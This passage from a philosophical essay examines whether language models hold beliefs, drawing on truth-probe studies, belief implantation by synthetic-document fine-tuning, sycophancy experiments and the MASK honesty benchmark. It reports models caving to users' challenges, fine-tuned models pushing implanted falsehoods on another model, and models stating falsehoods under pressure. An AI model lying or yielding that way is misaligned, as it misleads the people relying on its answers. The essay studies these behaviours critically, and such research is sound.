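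**Robustness** is whether the model still treats the implanted fact as true when challenged. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the implanted fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted and edited models often abandoned the fact. Fine-tuned models usually kept defending it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model to accept it. Longer reasoning made almost no difference to a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B. Persistence under challenge could be a sign of belief or of stubbornness, which is a question about stability.

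Slocum and colleagues first compared the models' internal representations using ordinary truth probes. After either fine-tuning or prompting, the probes generally classified the implanted claim as true and the fact it had replaced as false. This is a problem for anyone who infers beliefs from a probe, because the prompted models often dropped the claim as soon as someone challenged it. The probes classified a premise that a model had picked up from its prompt in much the same way as a claim that it would defend.

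A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted together. The researchers looked for any direction that separated the false facts from both the implanted truths and 20 ordinary ones, training each probe on 59 subjects and testing it on the sixtieth. The results for fine-tuning depended on how plausible the falsehood was:

| Kind of falsehood | Example | Could the strict probe detect it? |
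|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV league in 2022 | In two cases out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly yes |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Mostly yes |

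A probe can detect implanted falsehoods even if the model believes them. Slocum and colleagues found that their probe responded partly to how normal a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise. The probe also responded to features of hypothetical scenarios. This is more suggestive of disbelief, since a model might represent an implanted falsehood somewhat as it represents a supposition.

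The study's failures with blatant errors are its most useful results for judging integration. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A belief should be available for both tasks. The probability that the model assigned to the false answer before training accounted for about 60% of the variation in success on most measures. In this respect the model behaved like a believer, who should find a claim harder to accept when it conflicts with much of what they already believe.

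When researchers put a notice at the top of every training document saying that the contents were false, the notice weakened the effect of training on blatantly false claims but made little or no difference for more plausible ones. Yet the model could easily recognise that the documents were unreliable when asked. It had the information it needed to reject the claims, but training on the documents still changed what it said.

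### Inference or association?

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue in *How LLMs Might Think* that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association, as a person's mind might jump from "lawyer" to "unscrupulous". That jump is neither a judgement that lawyers are unscrupulous nor a conclusion drawn from anything else.

They distinguish associations from inferences by what can change them. If a plate of fish once made you sick, its smell may make you queasy for years, even after you learn that someone had poisoned it. The association weakens only through new experience, either smelling the fish repeatedly without getting sick (extinction) or smelling it along with something pleasant (counterconditioning). An inference can change when you are given a reason. If you infer from last night's rain that a patch of ground is wet, you stop once someone points out that the patch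 is under a roof.

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that further pretraining is a form of extinction and fine-tuning on human ratings a form of counterconditioning. Conversation is the hard case for their view, because a model told about the roof will usually change its answer. They reply that a model with frozen weights can't acquire a belief from what the user says, and that something it doesn't believe can't be its reason for anything.

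The argument from frozen weights seems too quick to me. Gottlieb and colleagues count active judgements as thoughts alongside stored beliefs, and a model's activations might contain an active judgement that the ground is under a roof. Such a judgement needn't be stored for long, since someone with severe amnesia can follow an argument that she will soon forget. Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that we don't yet know whether the activations contain judgements, but then the argument from frozen weights doesn't settle the matter.

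Their account of training is more persuasive, and the ignored warnings in Slocum and colleagues' documents support it. A side effect of the implanting supports it too. After training on documents about the drug Relyvrio, one model mentioned the drug when asked how to choose a career in healthcare policy, which looks like association. Mixing in web pages and marking the synthetic documents with a special tag made this much rarer. But the way someone acquires a belief needn't limit what she can do with it. Children learn by drill that seven eights are fifty-six, and then use it to work out how many chairs to put out. An association between cakes and 450°F could explain why that number appears in the oven's code, but it less easily explains a higher maintenance estimate, which requires that hotter ovens wear out sooner.

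Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account of inference, which Gottlieb and colleagues discuss, makes the contrast more exact. A *bare inferential transition* needn't be conscious or deliberate, but it must meet three conditions. Both states must have parts arranged in a structure, as sentences do. The system must have a built-in rule that applies to the states because of that structure, whatever they are about. Nothing else may intervene to cause the transition. For example, a system with the rule "from *F(x)* and *if F(x) then G(x)*, move to *G(x)*" would apply it to both chairs and gravity.

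Zhang and colleagues' ordinary network does poorly by this standard, because whether it could take the second step depended on which facts it had been trained to use. The version that ran through its layers twice comes closer to meeting the standard. Neither result is decisive, since Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that a system may have a rule built in and still break it often. Gottlieb and colleagues also cite evidence that models lack representations with the right kind of structure, though their argument doesn't depend on it. Cameron Buckner offers a rival account, on which inference is itself a refined form of association. If he is right, showing that models associate wouldn't show that they don't infer.

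Stich's remark about Chomsky suggests a test that doesn't require settling on a definition. Researchers could take a model with the implanted belief about cakes and tell it that if bakers *don't* normally bake cakes at 450°F, the meeting is on Thursday, and otherwise it is on Monday. They could then ask for the day without letting the model write out any steps. An answer of Monday would be hard to explain by association, because nothing in the model's training links cakes to weekdays and the mention of 450°F should, if anything, make Thursday more likely. If steering the representation of the claim about cakes towards falsity then changed the answer to Thursday, the model would be using the truth representation as a premise.

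## Are these states stable enough to be beliefs?

A model could use a claim as a premise in one answer and treat it as false two questions later. Suppose Nadia said it was raining, denied it five minutes later, and affirmed it again five minutes after that, all without looking outside. Nobody would know what she believed, even if she reasoned sensibly each time.

### What should stay the same, and what should change

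A belief should persist when the wording changes, because it is an attitude toward a claim, and different sentences can express the same claim. A state that appeared or disappeared depending on the phrasing would be a response to sentences more than to the world.

A belief should also last through a conversation. If Nadia's belief about the weather disappeared when somebody changed the subject, she couldn't plan a day's work around it.

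Finally, a belief should hold up when the believer supposes other things she hasn't ruled out. This is stability at a single moment rather than over time. Nadia may be 90% confident that the crew will finish on Friday, but only 20% confident if she supposes that the felt arrives late. If she hasn't ruled out a late delivery, her confidence is high but fragile.

Beliefs should change when the evidence warrants it, so how often a state changes matters less than whether it changes for good reasons.

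Herrmann and Levinstein include stability across rewordings in their coherence standard but deliberately leave out stability over time. Philosophers agree much less about how a person's beliefs at different times should fit together than about how her beliefs at one time should. Under the textbook rule, conditionalisation, a person who learns *E* should set her new confidence in any claim to her old confidence in it given *E*, but some philosophers deny that breaking this rule is irrational. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought in 2024 that methods for comparing probe readings over time were too immature to build a standard on, and they saw little reason to demand stability while training was still changing a model's weights. They allowed that it may be reasonable to require that, within one conversation, new information shouldn't generally dislodge some of a model's beliefs.

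### Belief as stably high confidence

Hannes Leitgeb makes stability part of rational belief. *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability* (Leitgeb, 2012) starts from the observation that people believe things without being certain of them. If they believed everything they were more than, say, 90% confident of, they could hold beliefs that can't all be true. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets and one winner, and Nadia is 99% confident that each ticket will lose. She would then believe of every ticket that it will lose, and also believe that one of them will win.

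Leitgeb's answer is that her confidence must be *stably* high. She believes *P* only if

Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t* for every *x* that she doesn't disbelieve,

where *t* is the threshold and Pr(*P* | *x*) is her confidence in *P* on the supposition that *x* is true. Suppose that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2. Her confidence that ticket 1 will lose then drops from 99% to 50%. If she hasn't ruled that supposition out, she doesn't believe that ticket 1 will lose, although she is nearly sure of it. Leitgeb, in *The Humean Thesis on Belief*, links the idea to David Hume's account of belief as a settled disposition, and to Brian Skyrms's work on probabilities that resist new information.

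Staffel (2015) argues in *Beliefs, buses and lotteries* that rational belief can't be stably high confidence. She grants that Leitgeb's theory reconciles three assumptions that had seemed incompatible: beliefs should be consistent, degrees of confidence should obey the laws of probability, and a rational person believes whatever they are sufficiently confident of. The theory is also only about rational belief, so a model that failed Leitgeb's condition might still have beliefs, but irrational ones, as people do.

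### A graded measure

Under Leitgeb's condition, a single troublesome supposition is enough to make a belief unstable. Dies and colleagues replaced this with a matter of degree, measured with their three-way probe for belief, disbelief and suspended judgement. The stability of a belief *P*, which they write γ(*P*), is

γ(*P*) = (number of non-rejected propositions *x* with Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*) ÷ (number of non-rejected propositions).

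The non-rejected propositions are all the other propositions that the model believes or suspends judgement on. The threshold *t* is the lowest probability of "true" that the probe assigns to any sentence it classifies as believed. Dies and colleagues estimated Pr(*P* | *x*) by training a second probe on sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*".

Take a model for which the threshold is 0.5 and "Oslo is in Norway" has a probability of 0.9 on its own. With invented probabilities and only five other propositions, the calculation looks like this:

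| Proposition the model hasn't rejected | Probability of "Oslo is in Norway" given it | Above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 0.93 | Yes |
| Bergen is in Norway | 0.95 | Yes |
| Surat is in India | 0.90 | Yes |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates (both invented) | 0.62 | Yes |
| Oslo is in Sweden | 0.15 | No |

Four of the five probabilities are above the threshold, so γ is 0.8. The probability should drop in the last row, since Oslo can't be in both countries. This drop lowers the stability because the model hasn't ruled out Sweden. "Paris is in France" could also have a probability of 0.9 but a stability of 1, if the model had rejected every rival claim.

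Dies and colleagues applied the measure to 12 models with between 3 billion and 72 billion weights. They calculated each model's average stability in three subjects, and the median across models was 0.88 for city locations, 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs and 0.74 for word definitions. A belief's probability alone typically accounted for only 39% to 47% of the variation in its stability, so the measure is not equivalent to probability.

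They then tested whether less stable beliefs change more when challenged. They paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, asked the model whether each was true, and challenged its answer three times. They measured how much the probability of the model's first answer changed with each challenge, then averaged the changes. If that probability went from 0.9 to 0.7, then 0.8, then 0.5, the changes would be 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, for an average of 0.2. The less stable beliefs changed more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

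The effect is consistent in direction but small. The typical difference in movement was between 0.01 and 0.03, and the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 cases. Dies and colleagues point out that movement includes rises in confidence as well as falls, so it doesn't show that a model changed its answer. The scores also depend on the choice of probe and on how researchers estimate the conditional probabilities. Dies and colleagues advise against trying to maximise stability, because a mistaken belief that resisted all counterevidence would be very stable.

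The labels for the second probe depended only on whether each half of the sentence was true, false or neither, not on whether one half had any bearing on the other. "Given that Oslo is in Sweden, Oslo is in Norway" would get the same label as a sentence that paired a falsehood about Palembang with a truth about Paris. The measure may therefore partly reflect how well the signal of a sentence's truth persists when that sentence is part of a longer one, which is closer to stability under rewording than to Leitgeb's idea.

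### Invented towns and familiar fictions

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested whether treating sentences about unreal things as true changes a model's judgements about real things. They compared invented content, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", with familiar fiction, such as a sentence placing the cartoon town of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. Their method, P-StaT, has two versions. In one, they trained a probe to separate true sentences from all others, then retrained it with the invented or fictional sentences relabelled as true. In the other, they used no probe, but put 100 such sentences at the start of the model's prompt and then asked whether a statement about real things was true, false or neither. The table gives the percentage of true test sentences, pooled over sixteen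 models, whose classification changed from "true" to "not true".

| Subject | Probe: invented | Probe: fiction | Answers: invented | Answers: fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2.1 | 0.4 | 36.3 | 26.1 |
| Medical uses | 4.5 | 0.6 | 27.1 | 24.6 |
| Word definitions | 32.7 | 4.1 | 21.4 | 18.4 |

Invented content was more disruptive than familiar fiction in every comparison. The probe columns show that invented sentences lie close to factual ones in activation space, so a boundary that includes them among the truths tends to exclude some factual sentences. These columns don't show a model giving up a belief, because the probe version changed only the labels and left the model as it was.

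The models' answers are better evidence of that, and they are less stable than the table suggests, because its percentages include true sentences that the models never judged true. Of the sentences about cities that the models did judge true at first, they stopped judging 59% true after the invented sentences and 43% after the fiction. Norminsk has nothing to do with where Surat is, so someone who believed the sentence about Surat would have had no reason to doubt it. Some of the loss may come from confusion about the task, since the models were small and some had never learned to follow instructions.

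### Truth directions that turn round

An ordinary-looking conversation can have a similar effect on the activations themselves. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe on the activations for the words "Yes" and "No" in reply to questions such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They then told the model that it was opposite day and showed it a couple of reversed answers. The probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. It may have detected the answer the model was supposed to give, so they trained a more robust probe that also had to work on opposite day.

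The more robust probe also gave reversed results when the researchers replayed a conversation in which a chatbot comes to describe itself as conscious, and another in which it praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. For questions about the conversation's topic, true and false answers swapped places along the truth direction, while answers to general science questions stayed roughly where they were. Gemma's own answers followed the same pattern. It got 99% of the general questions right with no conversation and 95% after either conversation, but its score on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero.

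The direction still classified general facts correctly in the same long conversation. So the change seems to lie in how the model treated the topic under discussion, not in whether the direction represented truth.

The change doesn't seem to be a response to evidence. In another script, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious, and the representations swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Good arguments on both sides might leave a person undecided, but they wouldn't change her mind every time the other side spoke. Science fiction stories about similar subjects had much less effect on the representations. Lampinen and colleagues think these results fit a model playing a role better than a change in its beliefs. However, they tested only a few conversations. They also measured the representations after the answer was already in place, so the measurements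 can't show that the representations caused the model's replies.

### Giving way to a user

Models also change their answers when a user merely disagrees. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed about 46% of their answers after being asked "are you sure?"

Some reversals are reasonable, because a challenge can be evidence. Suppose users challenge 60% of wrong answers but only 20% of right ones, so wrong answers are three times as likely to be challenged. After a challenge, a model that was 90% confident (odds of 9 to 1) should drop to 75% (3 to 1) and keep its answer. A model that was 60% confident should drop to 33% and reconsider. How far a believer yields to a challenge should therefore depend on how confident it was beforehand.

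*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested whether models keep their correct answers when a user challenges them. When asked "Are you sure?", the released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they had held loosely and between 6% and 52% of the most firmly held fifth. When the user instead proposed a different answer, Qwen2.5 nearly always gave way on its loosest answers but only about a quarter of the time on its firmest. Versions of OLMo-2, Mistral and Llama 3.1 gave way however firmly they had held the answer, which the paper calls compliance rather than updating on evidence.

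How often a model changes its answer also depends on how long its reply can be. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) had a user tell Qwen3-4B that its answer to a multiple-choice question didn't seem right. With replies of at most 96 tokens, the model abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. Its initial accuracy was 66%, so reconsidering with the longer replies raised accuracy by 5.7 points (0.34 × 43.2 − 0.66 × 13.6). Much of this instability is what one would want from a believer who reconsiders, but the model also gave up 11.3% of the right answers in which it had been at least 90% confident.

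Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found that models reconsidered much less when they had to answer briefly. Challenging an answer without offering an alternative almost never corrected a mistake. In a set of 81 persistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B, stating the right answer corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the phrasing. Stating a plausible wrong answer also often displaced a right one, so the models seem mostly to have adopted whatever answer the user supplied.

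Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) report in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that the most capable models are more selective about whose claims they follow. Four models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, received factual questions along with a claim that a wrong answer was correct. They followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than from the user, and more often when the source's stated record was better. When a source and the user backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answers mostly switched to the source's. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference, which counts against the idea that it was just flattering the user.

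However, the model that resisted users more also resisted credible sources more. When the researchers included cases in which the suggested answer was correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. Opus 5 also followed credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 was steadier, but it hardly distinguished bare assertions from well-supported ones, which a believer should be able to do.

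Wording also affects whether models accept a claim. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) presented 3,462 false claims to 18 models in 19 different ways. The models were more likely to accept that London is the capital of France when the claim came from an authority than when it was presented as the opinion of someone's brother, which is sensible. But they were also unusually likely to accept claims worded as if for a small child, though that tone is not evidence that a claim is true. Larger models accepted the false claims less often than smaller ones, whereas in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations the larger Gemma models shifted more. A model that resists a single false claim may still shift in a long conversation that leads it to play a role.

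### Inconsistent people and fragmented beliefs

People's beliefs aren't perfectly stable either. People defer to confident companions, answer differently when a question is reworded, and hold beliefs that conflict. So a model shouldn't need perfect stability to have beliefs. But people also have many beliefs that hold up wherever they are relevant, and the comparison supports attributing beliefs to models only if models do too. The general facts that held up through the chakra conversation suggest that Gemma does, while the P-StaT answers suggest that many smaller models don't, at least under that test.

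Some philosophers argue that a person's beliefs form separate fragments, each roughly coherent, with different fragments active in different contexts. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used different parts of this set of beliefs on different occasions, and corrected it when he noticed the conflict.

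Slocum and colleagues' model might have fragmented beliefs of this kind, since it used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve problems but rejected the law when criticising a text. So might a model that represents itself as conscious while arguing one side and as unconscious while arguing the other. On this account each model is still a single believer, whereas Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each session has a new agent would imply many believers.

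A defender of the fragmentation view could explain away any inconsistency by positing enough fragments. To be informative, the view has to predict which fragment will be active, and that fragment has to guide more than one kind of response while it is active. Lewis's case also suggests a test. Researchers could have the physics model solve a problem using the inverse cube law and then, in the same conversation, check its own solution for false assumptions. If its beliefs were merely fragmented, it should identify the conflict and use only one of the laws from then on, including in later problems. If it kept using one law to calculate and the other to criticize, its behavior would be closer to acceptance, in which someone uses whichever premise the task requires, than to Lewis's fragmented beliefs.

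Fragmentation would also limit what we can learn from a probe. A probe trained on isolated sentences would read the fragment those sentences activate, but a model deep in a conversation might be using a different one. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along the same direction could have opposite effects on a model's answers at different points in a conversation.

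## Can a model's sincere assertions show what it believes?

We usually find out what people believe by asking them. If a caller asks Nadia about the weather and she says that it's raining, he learns about both the weather and what she believes. Language models also answer questions, and reading an answer is much easier than training a probe. But an answer is good evidence of belief only if it is sincere, and sincerity is hard to establish for a model.

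### Moore's absurd sentence

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed a kind of sentence that is absurd to assert even though it may be true. Nadia can't sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although it could be raining without her believing it. She can sensibly say "It is raining, but my sister doesn't believe it" or "It rained yesterday, but I didn't believe it at the time". She can also suppose, for the sake of argument, that it is raining and that she doesn't believe it. Moore's explanation was that anyone who asserts something implies that they believe or know it. By asserting that it is raining, Nadia implies that she believes it, and she then denies this in the second half of the sentence. The clash comes from asserting the sentence, so it doesn't arise if she is only reading the words aloud from a worksheet.

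A liar also implies that she believes what she says, so only *sincere* assertion can be a mark of belief. But an assertion is sincere only if the speaker believes it. To conclude from Nadia's words that she believes it is raining, the caller has to assume that she is sincere, which means already assuming that she believes it.

In everyday life people avoid this circle by using other evidence. The caller may know that Nadia has nothing to gain by lying about rain and that she has just sent her crew home. Such evidence is harder to find for a chatbot. Its developers fine-tuned it on human ratings, so it may give an answer because raters tend to like such answers. A record of accuracy doesn't show that it believes what it says, because an encyclopedia can be accurate without believing anything.

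### Do chatbots assert anything?

*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) finds a serious case for saying that chatbots make assertions, though it acknowledges that producing a sentence isn't enough. If ants' trails happened to spell out "N'djamena is the capital of Chad", the ants wouldn't be asserting it. But chatbots are partly meant to give people information. People also complain when a chatbot presents a falsehood as fact, but not when it puts one in a story they asked for, so they already treat some of its outputs as assertions but not others. And chatbots do much of what listeners expect of someone who has asserted something, such as defending the claim, giving reasons for it, or withdrawing it when it turns out to be wrong.

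Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that this isn't enough. They require that a system's outputs have the function of describing the world. A model that has only learned to continue text fails this test, but one fine-tuned for correctness may pass. They also require that listeners can sanction the system for saying false things. This means that listeners must keep track of its credibility, the system must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for it. Chatbots may meet the first two conditions, since fine-tuning on ratings makes them responsive to people's judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots have interests that losing credibility could damage. They compare chatbots to a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. Nobody would say that the thermometer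 makes assertions or that pressing the button punishes it.

This objection matters more for the ethics of conversation than for belief. Someone with no reputation to lose could still say what she thinks, and her words would be evidence of it. If the only reason chatbots don't make assertions is that nothing is bad for them, their answers could still express beliefs.

Another objection is that, on many accounts, a speaker can assert something only if it can believe or disbelieve it. To show that chatbots assert things, one would then first have to show that they can have beliefs. Williams and Bayne reply partly by citing evidence of truth representations, including Marks and Tegmark's steering experiments. That is a reasonable defence of assertion, but because it relies on truth representations, a defender of model belief can't then use the same assertions as independent evidence that those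 representations are beliefs.

Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters". Like a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today, they have some of the abilities that assertion requires, but only in part. Williams and Bayne prefer this view to two other compromises. One treats a chatbot as a proxy, like a girl whose father sends her to the shop to ask for flour, but in most conversations nobody has sent the chatbot to speak for them. The other treats talking to a chatbot as make-believe, which leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, also finds the proxy view inadequate. He argues that responsibility for what a chatbot says seems to belong to the chatbot itself, so we must either deny that it speaks or broaden our idea of responsibility.

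### Knowing the rule

Assertion may also require a grasp of other minds, because a speaker normally intends her listener to recognise what she is doing. Tiehen argues in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* that models can't understand causal relations, and therefore can't understand minds or perform speech acts. Researchers can use Moore's sentence to test a narrower version of this worry, by checking whether a model's judgements about what people say depend on what the speakers would have to believe.

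Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, ran such a test on 12 models, 11 with publicly available weights and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. They used 200 simple claims to build sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and asked the models whether a speaker made sense in saying them. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than coherent ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences didn't generally make the models accept them more often.

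The researchers then changed the situation. A teacher asks Robin to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. The worksheet says "The side gate is closed", and Robin says "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This is how many percentage points the new setting added to the models' acceptance of three kinds of sentence, with and without written reasoning:

| What Robin says | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
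|---|---|---|
| The worksheet sentence, "but I don't believe that" | +53 | +40 |
| An ordinary coherent sentence | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

The models were therefore responding to whether Robin asserted the claim or only read it out. That fits a grasp of what assertion involves, but it also fits having read about Moore's paradox, a standard topic in philosophy. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues used a theory on which a listener works out a speaker's situation by asking when the speaker would say such a thing:

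Pr(situation | sentence) ∝ Pr(situation) × Pr(speaker says sentence | situation)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose Robin is equally likely to be in either of two situations. In the first, she would say the sentence 60% of the time, and in the second she would never say it. A listener who hears her say it should be certain that she is in the first.

The researchers asked each model how likely Robin was to say various sentences in each of 12 situations. Separately, they told it what Robin had said and asked how likely each situation was. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a claim is true but believes it is false, like someone on a glass skywalk who has seen the inspection reports and still expects to fall. Most of the models predicted that Robin would say the skywalk isn't safe, in line with the rule that people assert what they believe, and that she would not say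 "It is safe, but I don't believe it is". Yet when the researchers told them that Robin had said the second sentence, most of the same models gave this situation a substantial probability.

Such mismatches became more common when the models reasoned in writing. Depending on the model family, they then accepted 27% to 58% of the situations in which they had predicted that Robin wouldn't say the sentence. The Qwen models and Haiku also mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning on some of the tests. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. They acknowledge that written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of how a model reached its answer, but the mismatches don't depend on whether it is. Larger models might do better.

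A chatbot's own statements raise the problem more directly than these questions about what Robin may say. If a chatbot says that Paris is in France and adds that, as an AI, it has no beliefs, it has produced a version of Moore's sentence. Someone who takes the first statement as evidence of a belief needs a reason not to take the second as evidence that the chatbot has none.

### Who is speaking?

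Whether a statement is sincere depends on what the speaker believes, and a chatbot's statement has several possible speakers. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) lists candidates including the trained network, the hardware running it, the network as it runs in a single conversation (a virtual instance), and the persona.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the speaker as a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. He credits it with "quasi-beliefs", meaning that its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes anything. As Beckmann and Butlin explain, he doesn't identify the speaker with the trained network because the network is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different ones. He also rules out the hardware, because one reply might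 come from a data centre in New York and the next from Texas, while each machine handles many conversations at once. If a company switches a conversation to another model halfway through, Chalmers still counts one speaker, which he calls a thread.

Goldstein and Lederman are interpretationists, so they look for the entity whose behaviour we can best predict by attributing simple and coherent beliefs and desires to it (Beckmann and Butlin also summarise their argument). They reject the network as a whole because it behaves so differently for different users. An instance is a better candidate, since an observer can often predict what it will do by assuming that it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless and to do what the prompt asks.

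Beckmann and Butlin use a model's internal states to defend the view that the speaker is the instance. In one experiment, Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with someone grabbing a carrot. A state representing "rabbit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Attention then carried that state forward to later words. If a different model took over mid-line, it would receive the words already written but not the plan, and might choose another rhyme. On this view, the switch would replace one speaker with another.

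They also think the persona is a serious candidate. In a small experiment, they gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which a chatbot had gradually come to describe itself as conscious. Asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then shifted the stored activations from the chatbot's earlier replies slightly towards the normal assistant persona, leaving the text of the conversation unchanged. The model now called itself a "language model" all ten times. If a change of persona is a change of speaker, the two answers needn't conflict, and each speaker might be sincere.

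Others doubt that there is a single speaker behind a model's assertions. Shanahan suggests that what a model's "I" refers to may vary with context. Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting character a user seems to be talking to is an illusion, because too little connects one step of the computation with the next. Keeling and Street (2026) disagree with Birch and argue that such characters can have minds.

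Whether beliefs belong to the network or to each instance determines which statements researchers may compare as evidence. Conflicting answers from separate conversations would show inconsistency if the beliefs belong to the network, but perhaps only disagreement if they belong to instances. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's views develop while it reasons, and conclude that distinguishing an instance's beliefs from those of the underlying model will sometimes be useful. The distinction may matter less for well-known facts, since instances of one network share its weights and so presumably any beliefs stored in them.

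### Asking without pressure

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) try to find a model's beliefs by questioning it when it has no reason to lie. Their test has 1,500 examples, each built around a question with a settled answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for instance in a press statement. The researchers avoid prompts that offer new evidence, because these might change the model's beliefs.

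The researchers also ask the question neutrally three times. If it has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions about related details. A second language model extracts the claim from each answer. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief, and they count the statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief. They don't count a lie if the reply is evasive or the neutral answers are inconsistent. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic results 86.4% of the time.

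| Model | Examples on which it lied |
|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% |

None of the main models compared was clearly honest on more than 46% of the examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to give more accurate neutral answers (rank correlation 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). All these models are now old, so the lie rates are a poor guide to current ones, but the method is still useful for thinking about sincerity.

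Treating a model's answer to a neutral prompt as its belief assumes that the model is sincere when nothing pushes it to lie. Consistent answers don't guarantee sincerity, since a company's spokeswoman may give the official line every time a stranger asks, whatever she thinks. The assumption is plausible for the facts that MASK covers, such as the poverty rate, because models probably have no stock answers about them. It is much less plausible for questions such as whether a model is conscious, where fine-tuning may have taught the model a stock answer.

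Not every contradiction is a lie, either. Ren and colleagues define lying as stating something one doesn't believe in order to make someone else believe it, but they write the intent to mislead into their scenarios without checking whether the model has it. Butlin and Viebahn point out that people can make their own assertions through AI systems. When a model drafts a press statement, the company may be the one asserting it. Similarly, a human speechwriter who drafts a statement she doesn't believe might be complicit in a lie, but she wouldn't be making an insincere assertion herself.

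Ren and colleagues checked their method by asking GPT-4o afterwards, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether its statement had been true. Its replies agreed with their classification 83.6% of the time. This gives the method some support, but the follow-up and the neutral questions both ask about the same fact without pressure, so we would expect the answers to agree even if neither revealed a belief. Researchers could show the same statement to a new instance and present it as someone else's. If the new instance rejected it just as often, the original replies would be evidence more of fact-checking than of confession. The follow-up also tries to take the model out of its persona, so if the persona is the speaker, the lie and the admission come from different speakers.

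Comparing statements with choices is a better way to avoid the circularity. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's stated probability is a fairly good measure of the degree of belief they inferred from its answers as a whole, especially in the most capable models. If a weaker model gives an event a 60% chance but turns down a favourable bet on it, it isn't necessarily insincere, because its stated probabilities and its choices may reflect the same belief on different scales.

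### When the activations and the answer disagree

Researchers can also check a model's activations, which doesn't require assuming that the model is sincere. In experiments by Li and colleagues and by Burns and colleagues, probes sometimes recovered the right answer from a model's activations when the model gave a wrong one.

The probe may have computed an answer that these models never did, so its results don't show that the models believed one thing and said another. A model's assertions can also differ from its truth representations when it isn't lying. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Sturgeon and colleagues in which models played historical figures convincingly while their truth representations stayed largely intact.

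Ren and colleagues tried to close such gaps by training models to have activations closer to those produced by a prompt asking for honesty. Honesty scores rose by 6.6 points for Llama-2-7B and 13.1 for Llama-2-13B. Simply telling the models to be honest raised the scores by 12.2 and 8.8 points, respectively. The training used the difference between honest and dishonest instructions, so it may have strengthened a tendency to follow the honest one without changing what the models represented as true.

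A stronger test would combine a statement made under pressure, a probe reading and a decision in one conversation. Suppose a model reads a report that a bridge failed its inspection, then writes a press statement saying that it passed. Researchers could probe its representation of "the bridge passed" while it writes, and afterwards ask it to plan a route for a heavy lorry. If the probe classifies that claim as false and the model routes the lorry away from the bridge, they have good evidence that the press statement didn't express a belief. They could also infer that the model probably believes the bridge failed, without relying on anything it asserted.

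## Could the state be a supposition or a pretence?

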